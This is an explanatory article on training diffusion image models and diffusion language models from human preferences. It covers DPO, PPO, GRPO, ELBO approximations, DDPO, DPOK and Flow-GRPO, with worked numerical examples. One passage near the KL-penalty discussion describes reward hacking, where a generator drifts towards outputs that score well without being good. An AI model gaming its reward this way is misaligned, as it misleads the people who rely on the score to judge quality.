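# Training diffusion image and language models on human preferences

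## What are diffusion generators, and what does preference training do to a model?

Diffusion models generate images, text or other data by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. Most text-to-image systems work this way, and researchers now build large language models on the same principle. Preference training begins once a model can already generate. People compare pairs of outputs, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the standard algorithms for autoregressive models, which most chatbots use. These models generate a sequence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, conditioning each token on those before it.

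### Generating by removing noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that diffusion could produce high-quality images. Their method has a forward half, which destroys images and involves no learning, and a reverse half, which a neural network has to learn. The forward half takes a training image x_0 and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of T steps:

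x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · (fresh noise)

The β_t are small numbers chosen in advance. Ho and his co-authors used T = 1000 and let β_t grow from 0.0001 to 0.02. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so there is a shortcut from the clean image to any step:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t = (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_t)

and ε is standard Gaussian noise. With that schedule √ᾱ_t falls to about 0.006 by the last step, so x_T is pure noise for all practical purposes.

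The reverse half goes back one step at a time. Each step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with a fixed spread σ_t, and the network supplies the mean. It does so indirectly, by predicting the noise in x_t. Subtracting a suitable share of the prediction gives the mean:

μ_θ(x_t, t) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t)

Each training update picks an image, a random step t and some noise ε, computes x_t with the shortcut, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Generation starts from a random x_T and applies the reverse step T times. The states from x_T to x_0 form the denoising trajectory. Every step but the last adds fresh noise, so two runs from the same starting point produce different images.

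A text-to-image model takes the prompt as an extra input and usually works on a compressed version of the image. For example, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) runs the whole process in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder and encodes the prompt with frozen text models.

The model Esser and colleagues trained belongs to a close relative of diffusion, flow matching. A flow matching model learns a velocity field, meaning a direction and speed of travel for every noisy image at every time t. In the notation of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, x_0 is a data sample, x_1 is a noise sample, and the states between them lie on a straight line:

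x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1, with t between 0 and 1

The velocity along that line is x_1 − x_0, so the training loss is the average of ‖(x_1 − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t)‖². (Conventions differ. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) puts noise at time 0 and data at time 1, which flips the signs.) Generation starts at t = 1 and moves against the velocity in steps of size Δ:

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, t)

A pixel with clean value 0.8 and noise value −0.4 has the value 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5 at t = 0.25, and its velocity is −1.2. Stepping back by 0.25 to t = 0 gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the clean value. The update contains no random term, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

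Lines from many different image–noise pairs pass through the same noisy point, and the network can learn only the average velocity there. Following these averages gives curved paths, and *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) stresses that this would be true even with a perfect network, because the curvature comes from the true average velocities. A straight path would need only one step, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the flow matching model that Liu and colleagues use, takes 40 by default.

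Flow matching differs less from ordinary diffusion than the change of vocabulary suggests. Esser and colleagues show that the velocity loss is a noise-prediction loss with different weights on the noise levels, and that these weights matter. They trained 61 combinations of loss and schedule on each of two datasets and ranked the results. Plain flow matching, with t drawn uniformly, did worse than an older noise-prediction variant (average rank 5.67 against 2.88). Flow matching ranked first, at 1.54, when they drew t more often from the middle of the range, where the prediction is hardest.

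Text needs another kind of noise, since a word has no obvious half-noisy state. Masked diffusion language models hide words instead. LLaDA, the model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, has 8 billion parameters and learned from 2.3 trillion tokens. Its forward process picks t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token by a mask with probability t, independently of the others. A network then takes the damaged text and gives a probability for every possible token at every masked position. The loss is the average of

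−(1/t) · Σ log p_θ(original token | damaged text), summed over the masked positions

Generation starts with nothing but masks. To move from time t to an earlier time s, the network guesses all the masked tokens at once, and the sampler then masks a fraction s/t of the guesses again. In principle it should choose these at random. In practice LLaDA can put the least confident ones back under the mask, which works well. Suppose the prompt asks what the cat did and the answer has room for four words. With a square for each mask, a run might go like this:

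- t = 1: ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢
- t = 0.5: The cat ▢ ▢
- t = 0.25: The cat ▢ asleep
- t = 0: The cat fell asleep

On the first pass the network might guess "The cat was hungry", with high confidence in the first two words and little in the others. Half the guesses must be discarded, so "was" and "hungry" are removed. On the second pass "The cat" is part of the input, and the most confident guess is "asleep" as the fourth word. On the third pass the network uses the words on both sides of the gap to fill in "fell". An autoregressive model could not have filled in the fourth word before the third. Text diffusion can also corrupt a sentence by replacing words with random others from the vocabulary. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) lists one such method, multinomial diffusion, among the first attempts of 2021.

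Diffusion language models are appealing partly because they can be fast, since one pass can settle many tokens. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites two commercial systems, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, with reported speeds of thousands of tokens per second. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) kept LLaDA's objective and size but trained the model on 12 trillion tokens. Their base model roughly matches Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, averaging 63.9 to its 63.3 on eight benchmarks. Among the versions tuned to follow instructions, the diffusion model trails by ten points, 67.1 to 77.1 on seven benchmarks. The team suspects that most of this gap comes from reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 went through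 and their model did not. They did not test this, and the two models differ in other ways too.

### Learning from comparisons

An autoregressive model computes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. One pass through the network gives all these token probabilities for a finished answer, so log π(y|x), the sum of their logarithms, is exact and takes little compute. The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is anything that gives a probability to each possible action or output. Preference training moves probability from answers people reject to answers people like.

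It starts with the comparisons. For one prompt the model produces two answers, and a person marks one as preferred (y_w) and the other as rejected (y_l). The Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r(x, y) and that

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons and a lead of 2 wins 88%. A reward model is a network that learns to output these scores by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs. It judges finished outputs and needs no probabilities from the generator. The assumption behind it is a strong one, though. With a single scale, preferences cannot run in a circle, and real disagreement between people shows up as noise around one shared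 score.

The obvious next move is to push the generator towards whatever scores highest. But a reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it learned from, and a generator under enough pressure will drift to outputs that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. The standard objective therefore puts a price on drifting:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

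The expectation is over prompts and over answers sampled from π_θ, the model being trained. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the same sampled answers, so computing it requires the log-probability of each answer under both models. It is zero when the two models agree on the probability of every answer. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

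This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_r itself, which is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

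Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. The higher-reward answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers. DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

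r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z(x) term is the same in both, so it cancels. What is left contains nothing but the policy and the reference model. Put the model in training in the place of π_r, fit it to the human choices by maximum likelihood, and the result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

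Training needs four log-probabilities for every pair, one for each answer under each model, but no separate reward model or fresh samples. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update then raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight, and the weight fades once the model ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the text could degenerate into repetition. In their experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning.

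Reinforcement learning works on fresh outputs. The model generates, a reward model or a rule scores the result, and a policy gradient step changes θ in the direction A · ∇ log π_θ(y|x). The advantage A measures how much better the output scored than expected. Fresh samples are expensive, so one batch often serves several updates, and by the second update the model is no longer the one that generated the batch. A likelihood ratio corrects for this, token by token:

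ρ = π_θ(token | prompt, earlier tokens) / π_old(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Maximising ρA alone would lead to updates that are too large. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), instead maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where clip keeps the ratio within the stated range and ε is now a small number rather than noise. If ε = 0.2, the term for a token with A = 1 is 1.2 at a ratio of 1.2 and still 1.2 at a ratio of 1.5, so raising the ratio further gains nothing. For A = −1, lowering the ratio below 0.8 gains nothing. The minimum matters when the ratio has moved the wrong way. With A = −1 and a ratio of 1.5, the term is −1.5 rather than the −1.2 that clipping alone would give, and maximising it pushes the token's probability back down.

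PPO also needs a value network to supply the "expected" score, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. For each prompt the model generates a group of G outputs, and the group provides its own yardstick:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

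If four samples have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, their mean is 0.55 and their deviations from it are 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. The squared deviations average 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25. Dividing each deviation by 0.25 gives advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also averages the squares by dividing by the group size G. Dividing by G − 1 would shrink all four advantages by the same factor. Every token of the first sample gets 1.4, and every token of the last gets −1.4. If the rewards were a hundred times closer together, the advantages would be the same, so GRPO pushes as hard on trivial differences in a nearly tied group as it does on large ones.

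The rest of the GRPO objective is PPO's clipped term, averaged over tokens and samples, minus β times a KL penalty. Computing it requires each token's probability under three models: the current one, the one that generated the batch and the reference. With 64 samples per question and β = 0.04, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

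### A bound in place of a probability

For a diffusion model log π(y|x) is out of reach, because a great many denoising trajectories can end in the same output. There is a computable substitute, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. For images, write q for the forward noising process and p_θ for the learned reverse process. The probability of an image is an average over forward trajectories, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

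log p_θ(x_0) = log E_q[p_θ(x_0, …, x_T) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0)] ≥ E_q[log(p_θ(x_0, …, x_T) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0))]

The right-hand side is the ELBO. We can easily estimate it by noising the image and evaluating the individual steps, each of which has a known formula. The bound is exact when the model's trajectories ending at x_0 have the same distribution as the forward process's trajectories from x_0, and it falls further below the true log-likelihood the more the two distributions differ.

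For masked text, the ELBO is LLaDA's training loss with the sign reversed. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write it for an answer y to a prompt x as an average over random times t and random masks. In the earlier example, "The cat fell asleep", one draw might have t = 0.5 and mask the last two words, which the network gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. That draw contributes (1/0.5) × (log 0.5 + log 0.4) = −3.22. Another draw, with t = 0.25 and only "cat" masked, at probability 0.8, contributes −0.89. The average over all draws is the ELBO, which never exceeds log π(y|x), but a single draw can be above or below log π(y|x).

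A higher bound doesn't necessarily mean better output, either. Ho and colleagues trained one network on the true bound and another on the simple squared error given earlier, both on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The first had a slightly better bound, at 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75 (lower is better). But it had a much worse FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, at 13.51 against 3.17 for the second (lower is again better).

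## Why can the language-model recipe not be applied unchanged?

Standard preference training relies on the probability of a finished output, which an autoregressive model supplies cheaply. It also needs some way to pass a judgement on the output back to the decisions that produced it. Denoising gets in the way at five points:

- Many trajectories can end in the same output, and the output's probability is a sum over all of them.
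- The sampler (the number of steps, the order of filling in, any guidance) changes the output distribution, so a model can train under one distribution and run under another.
- The reward arrives only at the end, after dozens of steps that may have helped or hurt.
- Flow matching models sample without randomness, which leaves their steps without usable probabilities.
- Every sample takes many network passes, and computing its probability can take as many again.

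### Many paths to one text

An autoregressive model can write "The cat fell asleep" in only one way, from left to right. A masked diffusion model that fills in one word at a time can write it in 24 orders, and in 75 if it may also fill in several words at once. For ten words the numbers are about 3.6 million and 102 million. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, write the probability of a text x as a sum over all these orders σ:

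p(x) = Σ_σ Π_t P(fill in positions σ_t next) · P(the tokens of x at those positions)

Both factors depend on what the earlier steps have filled in. The network sees a different series of half-finished texts for each order, so each term of the sum needs its own passes through the network. For images, the sum becomes an integral over every possible series of noisy images.

Suppose a model has two positions to fill and should write "A B". With both positions masked, it gives A a probability of 0.6 in the first position and B a probability of 0.3 in the second. Filling in A first raises the probability of B to 0.9, while filling in B first raises the probability of A to 0.8.

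| How the sampler fills the positions | Probability of "A B" |
|---|---|
| First position, then second | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Second position, then first | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| One at a time, in random order | (0.54 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.39 |
| Both at once | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |

The network is the same in every row. The ELBO applies to the third row because it is a lower bound on the log-probability under the random-order sampler. It averages the logarithms of the two orders' probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, which gives ½(log 0.54 + log 0.24) = log 0.36. This corresponds to a probability of 0.36, the geometric mean, while the true value is 0.39. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved that the bound is an average of log-probabilities over random orders for texts of any length.

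A geometric mean equals the ordinary mean only when all the numbers are the same, so the bound is tight only when every order gives the text the same probability. A perfect network would meet this condition, because P(A) · P(B given A) equals P(B) · P(A given B) by the rules of probability. A real network learns these conditional probabilities separately, without any guarantee that they are consistent.

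Filling in both positions at once causes a separate problem, even with a perfect network. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) give a model two masked words and a prompt that allows either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*. If each answer is right half the time, the exact probabilities are 0.5 for "Harry" and 0.5 for "Wars", so a sampler that draws the two words independently will write "Harry Wars" a quarter of the time. In their experiment, "Harry Wars" was the most likely pair. Training methods that score a text from a single fully masked pass also multiply the words' separate probabilities. The result is called the mean-field estimate, and for "A B" it is 0.18.

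GRPO has a further difficulty because it uses a likelihood ratio for each token, given the tokens before it. The probability of B is 0.3 or 0.9, depending on which tokens count as coming before it. *d-TreeRPO* (Pan, Tao et al., 2025) defines a token's probability as its average over orders, which under random order is 0.6 for B and 0.7 for A. The product of these, 0.42, is not the probability of "A B" under any sampler in the table. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han et al., 2025) concludes that the token is the wrong unit and treats the whole answer as a single action.

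### The sampler is part of the policy

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) defines its training objective for an image model "assuming a fixed sampler". This condition matters because changing the sampler changes the policy, even if the model's parameters stay the same, as the table shows.

Ordinary training of a masked model already has a mismatch of this kind. *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network learns from text with random gaps, but in use sees only the half-finished texts produced by its own earlier choices. Most large masked models, such as LLaDA, first fill in the positions they are most confident about, rather than choosing positions at random. Turok and colleagues therefore object that the ELBO bounds the likelihood of a random-order sampler that few people use.

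A text's probability is easier to compute under the usual sampler than under the random one. The usual sampler picks the next position from the network's predictions by a fixed rule, so any given text has only one possible order, and the sum over orders has a single term. Replaying the rule with the text's own tokens gives the exact probability and takes one network pass per step. In the example, suppose the most likely token for the second position is C, with a probability of 0.59. The rule then fills the first position first, because A has a probability of 0.6 there, and the probability of "A B" is exactly 0.54.

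If a training update raises the probability of A given B from 0.8 to 0.95, the ELBO rises from log 0.36 to log 0.39, and a method that relies on it estimates a likelihood ratio of 1.09. The true ratio for the sampler in use is 1, because it fills the first position first. But the exact probability is also a problem, because it can change abruptly when the order switches. If an update moves C from 0.59 to 0.61, the rule switches to the other order, and the probability of "A B" drops from 0.54 to 0.24, although the network's four probabilities for A and B are unchanged.

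Turok and colleagues measured the discrepancy in LLaDA by scoring it both ways on Wikitext, a set of encyclopedia articles. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (lower is better), was 15.29 by the ELBO and 14.50 by the exact method. Over 200 tokens, this difference of about 5% per token compounds to a factor of about 40,000 in the probability of the text. When they used the exact method to choose between multiple-choice answers, LLaDA's accuracy rose on all six tasks, by up to 9.7 points.

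Ou, Han and their co-authors nevertheless call the ELBO tight in practice. The gap is indeed small per token, and preference training compares two models on the same text, so any part of the gap they share cancels out. The harm comes from changes in the gap as the model trains, as in the example.

Most image models have their own version of the problem because they use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, note that guided images come from a sharper distribution than the one whose likelihood appears in the training objective. They leave guidance out of training for this reason and because it doubles the computation needed for sampling. On GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in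 the right number, colour and place, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.24 before training in their set-up and 0.63 in that of Liu and colleagues. Guidance probably accounts for most of the difference.

Some mismatches between training and generation do little harm. Liu and colleagues trained on images made in 10 steps, then generated images in 40, and found no loss of quality from the difference.

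### One reward for many steps

Black and colleagues give every denoising step a reward of zero except the last, which receives the finished image's score. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) explains that image reward models can't easily score the intermediate steps because they rely on clean visual detail, which noisy states lack. The simplest solution is to give every step in the trajectory the same advantage.

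GRPO does the same with the tokens of a language model, so this difficulty is not peculiar to diffusion. The uniform split is still a crude one. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, took the network's running estimate of the clean image at each step and scored that. They show two trajectories for one prompt that both finish at about 0.90. One dips at t = 0.86 and the other drops sharply at t = 0.71 before each recovers. With equal credit, training reinforces the steps that made the image worse as strongly as the steps that repaired it. (Scores of such early estimates are themselves shaky, since the estimates are blurry and the reward model learned from finished images.)

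For text, the order in which tokens are filled in adds another complication. The reward depends only on the finished text, so "A B" gets the same reward whichever token came first. Suppose the sampler chooses the order at random and places A first, with probability 0.6 for A and then 0.9 for B, a product of 0.54. For B first, the product is 0.24. A policy gradient can use the probability of the sampled path, which raises only the 0.6 and the 0.9. It can instead use the total probability of "A B", whose gradient weights each order by how likely it is to have produced the text. The weights are 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or 69%, for A first and 31% for B first.

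Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *FEROM* that the two gradients are equal on average and that the second never has the higher variance, because it removes the randomness of which order was sampled. Computing the second gradient exactly requires going through all the orders again, which is infeasible for a long text. The gradient of the ELBO differs from both because it gives each of the two orders a weight of 50%, however unlikely one of them is.

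### Steps without probabilities

Each step of an ordinary diffusion model adds fresh noise, which gives the step a Gaussian probability density that is easy to compute. A flow matching step adds no noise, so it has only one possible result from a given starting point. In the earlier example, a velocity of −1.2 carried a pixel from 0.5 to 0.8. If a training update changes the velocity to −1.3, the same step leads to 0.825. The new model can't produce the recorded 0.8 from that starting point, so the likelihood ratio for the step is zero even though the update was tiny.

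Suppose instead that each step added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio at 0.8 would then be exp(−0.025² / (2 × 0.1²)), or about 0.97, which PPO and GRPO can easily handle. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the ratio would be about 0.04, and it approaches zero as the standard deviation shrinks to zero.

The finished image has a probability density because the starting noise is random. Computing it requires the divergence of the velocity field, which measures how much the flow spreads or squeezes neighbouring points, and Liu and colleagues rule this out because it takes too much computation. They worry more about exploration. Different starting noise still gives different images for the same prompt, so the samples in a group can be compared, but each starting point fixes every step that follows. In their experiments, training was much less efficient when they reduced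 the randomness. They therefore add noise back into each step in a way that keeps the overall distribution of images the same.

### What a probability costs

Like a diffusion model, an autoregressive model needs many passes to generate an output, one for each token, but it can score a finished answer in a single pass. A diffusion model needs one pass per denoising step to score a trajectory, typically 50 to 1,000 according to Ou, Han and colleagues, and training has to send gradients back through all of them.

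Sampling alone takes a lot of computation for images. A group of 16 images at 40 steps each takes 640 passes through the model, or 1,280 with guidance, to get one set of rewards for one prompt. The same group takes 160 passes at 10 steps without guidance.

The ELBO takes much less computation, since practitioners usually estimate it from only two to four random maskings. But such estimates are noisy, as the two-token example shows. One version masks both tokens half the time, which gives log 0.6 + log 0.3 = log 0.18. Otherwise it masks one token at random and doubles the logarithm of that token's predicted probability, which gives log 0.81 if the token is B and log 0.64 if it is A. These estimates average to log 0.36, as they should, but none of them is close to it. A likelihood ratio is the exponential of the difference between two such estimates. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning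 for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the bias and variance that the noise can add to GRPO's loss, and both limits grow with the noise.

### Two ways out

Researchers have responded in two broad ways. The first treats each denoising step as an action and uses its step-level likelihood, the probability of the next state given the current one. Black and colleagues do this for images. In the text example, a run that placed A first would contribute the probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* that choosing which position to fill is also part of the action and should have its own probability. The step probabilities can be exact, but the method needs random steps, a record of the trajectory, and a network pass for every step it trains on.

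The other response is to estimate the output-level likelihood, the probability of the finished image or text, using a substitute such as the ELBO or the mean-field product. This requires only the finished output, so any sampler can supply the training data, including a deterministic one. Choi and colleagues point out that the intermediate states need not be stored. However, the estimate may be loose or noisy, or may correspond to a different sampler from the one in use. With DPO there is often little choice but to use such an estimate, because datasets of preferred and rejected outputs seldom include the trajectories that led to them.

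## How can each denoising step be treated as an action?

In 2023 Black and colleagues trained text-to-image models with policy gradients that use the probability of each denoising step instead of that of the finished image. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), describes generation as a series of decisions:

- The state is (c, t, x_t), meaning the prompt c, the step number and the current noisy image.
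- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}.
- The policy is the Gaussian p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), with mean μ_θ and a fixed spread σ_t.
- The reward is r(x_0, c) after the last step and zero before it.

### DDPO and its two gradients

The aim is to raise J(θ), the average of r(x_0, c) over the trajectories that the model generates. A trajectory's probability is the probability of its starting noise times the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient of the average reward is itself an average over trajectories:

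∇J = E[r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

The term for the starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on θ. This formula does not require a bound on the image's probability or a differentiable reward, so the reward can even be the size of a compressed file.

For a Gaussian step, ∇log p_θ equals (x_{t−1} − μ_θ)/σ_t² times the gradient of the mean, and x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the noise that the sampler drew. Suppose a pixel's mean is 0.50, its standard deviation is 0.1 and the sampler draws 0.58. The gradient with respect to the mean is 0.08/0.01 = 8. The update pushes the mean towards 0.58 if the image turns out better than usual and away from it if the image is worse. Averaged over many images, the useful pushes add up and the accidental ones cancel. Black and colleagues define what is usual by keeping a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each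 prompt, while GRPO calculates both from a group of fresh samples.

This first gradient allows only one update per batch, because the trajectories must come from the current model. The second gradient reuses them with a likelihood ratio for each step:

∇J ≈ E_old[r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ρ_t · ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)], where ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

If an update moves the pixel's mean from 0.50 to 0.51, the ratio for the recorded 0.58 is exp((0.08² − 0.07²)/(2 × 0.1²)), or 1.08. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the steps in the trajectory (50 in these experiments), but the product would vary enormously. Using each step's ratio alone is accurate only while the two models stay close, so Black and colleagues clip the ratios as PPO does. Their clip range is 0.0001, 2,000 times narrower than the 0.2 in the earlier PPO example.

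Stable Diffusion v1.4 was fine-tuned for four rewards. Two were based on the image's JPEG file size, one favouring smaller files and the other larger ones. These are good test cases because captions rarely mention file size, so it is hard to control through a prompt. The third reward was a score from an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the fourth, a vision-language model described the image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

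On the first three tasks, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression, which retrains the model on its own images, giving more weight to those that score well. The second gradient did slightly better than the first, probably because it allows four updates per batch of 256 images. Fresher data does not fully explain DDPO's lead. Reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 images at a time, but when Black and colleagues made it collect smaller batches more often, it improved only up to a point and never caught up.

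Most of these results are learning curves. In one numerical result, fine-tuning on the prompt "wolf" raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 reward evaluations. Steering the original model with the predictor's gradients during sampling reached only 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model.

Training with the description-based reward showed why it helps to use many prompts at once. The original model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had nothing to reinforce. The model improved on this prompt because it was also learning from other animals on bikes. The effects carried over to animals and objects outside the training set, and to a new activity, taking an exam.

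Black and colleagues kept classifier-free guidance and trained on the guided prediction, so that the policy matched the sampler. In their tests with reward-weighted training, training on the unguided prediction made no difference in the first round but quickly ruined the model in later ones. They suspect that each update left the guidance strength poorly suited to the network, which then produced worse images for the next round of training.

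### A penalty that can be computed step by step

DDPO has no KL penalty, so only the clipping and an early stop keep the model near its starting point. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed almost the same policy gradient at the same time and added the penalty. Ideally it would compare the distributions of finished images, KL(p_θ(x_0|c) ‖ p_ref(x_0|c)), but neither probability is available. Fan and colleagues prove that

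KL(p_θ(x_0|c) ‖ p_ref(x_0|c)) ≤ Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1}|x_t, c))]

where the expectation is over noisy images x_t from the model in training. The inequality follows from two general facts. Ignoring part of an outcome can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between finished images is at most the divergence between whole trajectories. And the divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step, because both models start from the same noise distribution.

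Each term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same spread and so reduces to ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ_t²). The bound can be loose. If a trained model shifts every image slightly at one step and exactly undoes the shift at the next, the finished images are unchanged, but the penalty includes both steps. Fan and colleagues' gradient also only approximates the gradient of the penalised objective because, to save computation, they drop the term for how the parameters affect which noisy images the model produces.

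They tested the penalty on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the ImageReward model. Training with the penalty reached both a high reward and a high aesthetic score, while training without it could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. In a separate comparison on four prompts, eight human raters preferred the images from reinforcement learning to those from reward-weighted supervised training, for both quality and agreement with the prompt. Training on 183 prompts at once raised the average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35.

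The case for the penalty is weaker than this suggests. Black and colleagues trained one model on all four prompts without a penalty, and got higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores than Fan and colleagues had reported for their four separate models. But they compared results from their own settings with the published scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Their training run also began to deteriorate within 25,000 reward evaluations, when the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" started to fall.

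### Putting noise back into flow matching

DDPO and DPOK depend on the noise added at each step, but flow matching models add none. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues add noise with a new sampler, without changing the network. The sampler also compensates for the added noise, so that the noisy images at every time t have the same distribution as before.

The noisy images at time t have density p_t. Time runs down from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), and the ordinary sampler moves each image by −v_θ per unit of time. Adding random noise of strength σ_t would spread the images out, changing the density at a rate of (σ_t²/2) ∇²p_t, which equals ∇ · (p_t · (σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t). A drift of −(σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t, which pushes images out of crowded regions, would change the density at the same rate. Adding the opposite drift, +(σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t, therefore exactly cancels the noise's effect on the density.

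The quantity ∇log p_t, known as the score, looks like something that would need a second network. For flow matching it follows from the velocity. The network's estimate of the noise in x_t is x̂_1 = x_t + (1 − t) v_θ(x_t, t), and the score is −x̂_1/t. With a positive step size Δ, the new update is

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ · [v_θ(x_t, t) + (σ_t²/2t) · x̂_1] + σ_t √Δ · (fresh noise)

The middle term removes some of the old noise to offset the new noise. Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a √(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7. In the earlier example, a pixel had the value 0.5 at t = 0.25, with a velocity of −1.2 and an estimated noise of −0.4. An ordinary step of 0.1 moves the pixel to exactly 0.62. The stochastic step samples its new value from a Gaussian with a mean of 0.633 and a standard deviation of 0.128. GRPO can then proceed as it does for text, with one likelihood ratio per step.

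The two distributions match exactly only for infinitely small steps. At t = 0.15 the noise should have a strength of 0.15, but the old and new noise in this example combine to 0.173, 16% too much. A step of 0.025 from the same point would give an excess of only 0.5%. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose 40-step stochastic samples looked the same as ordinary ones, while their 10-step samples had drifting colours and blurred details.

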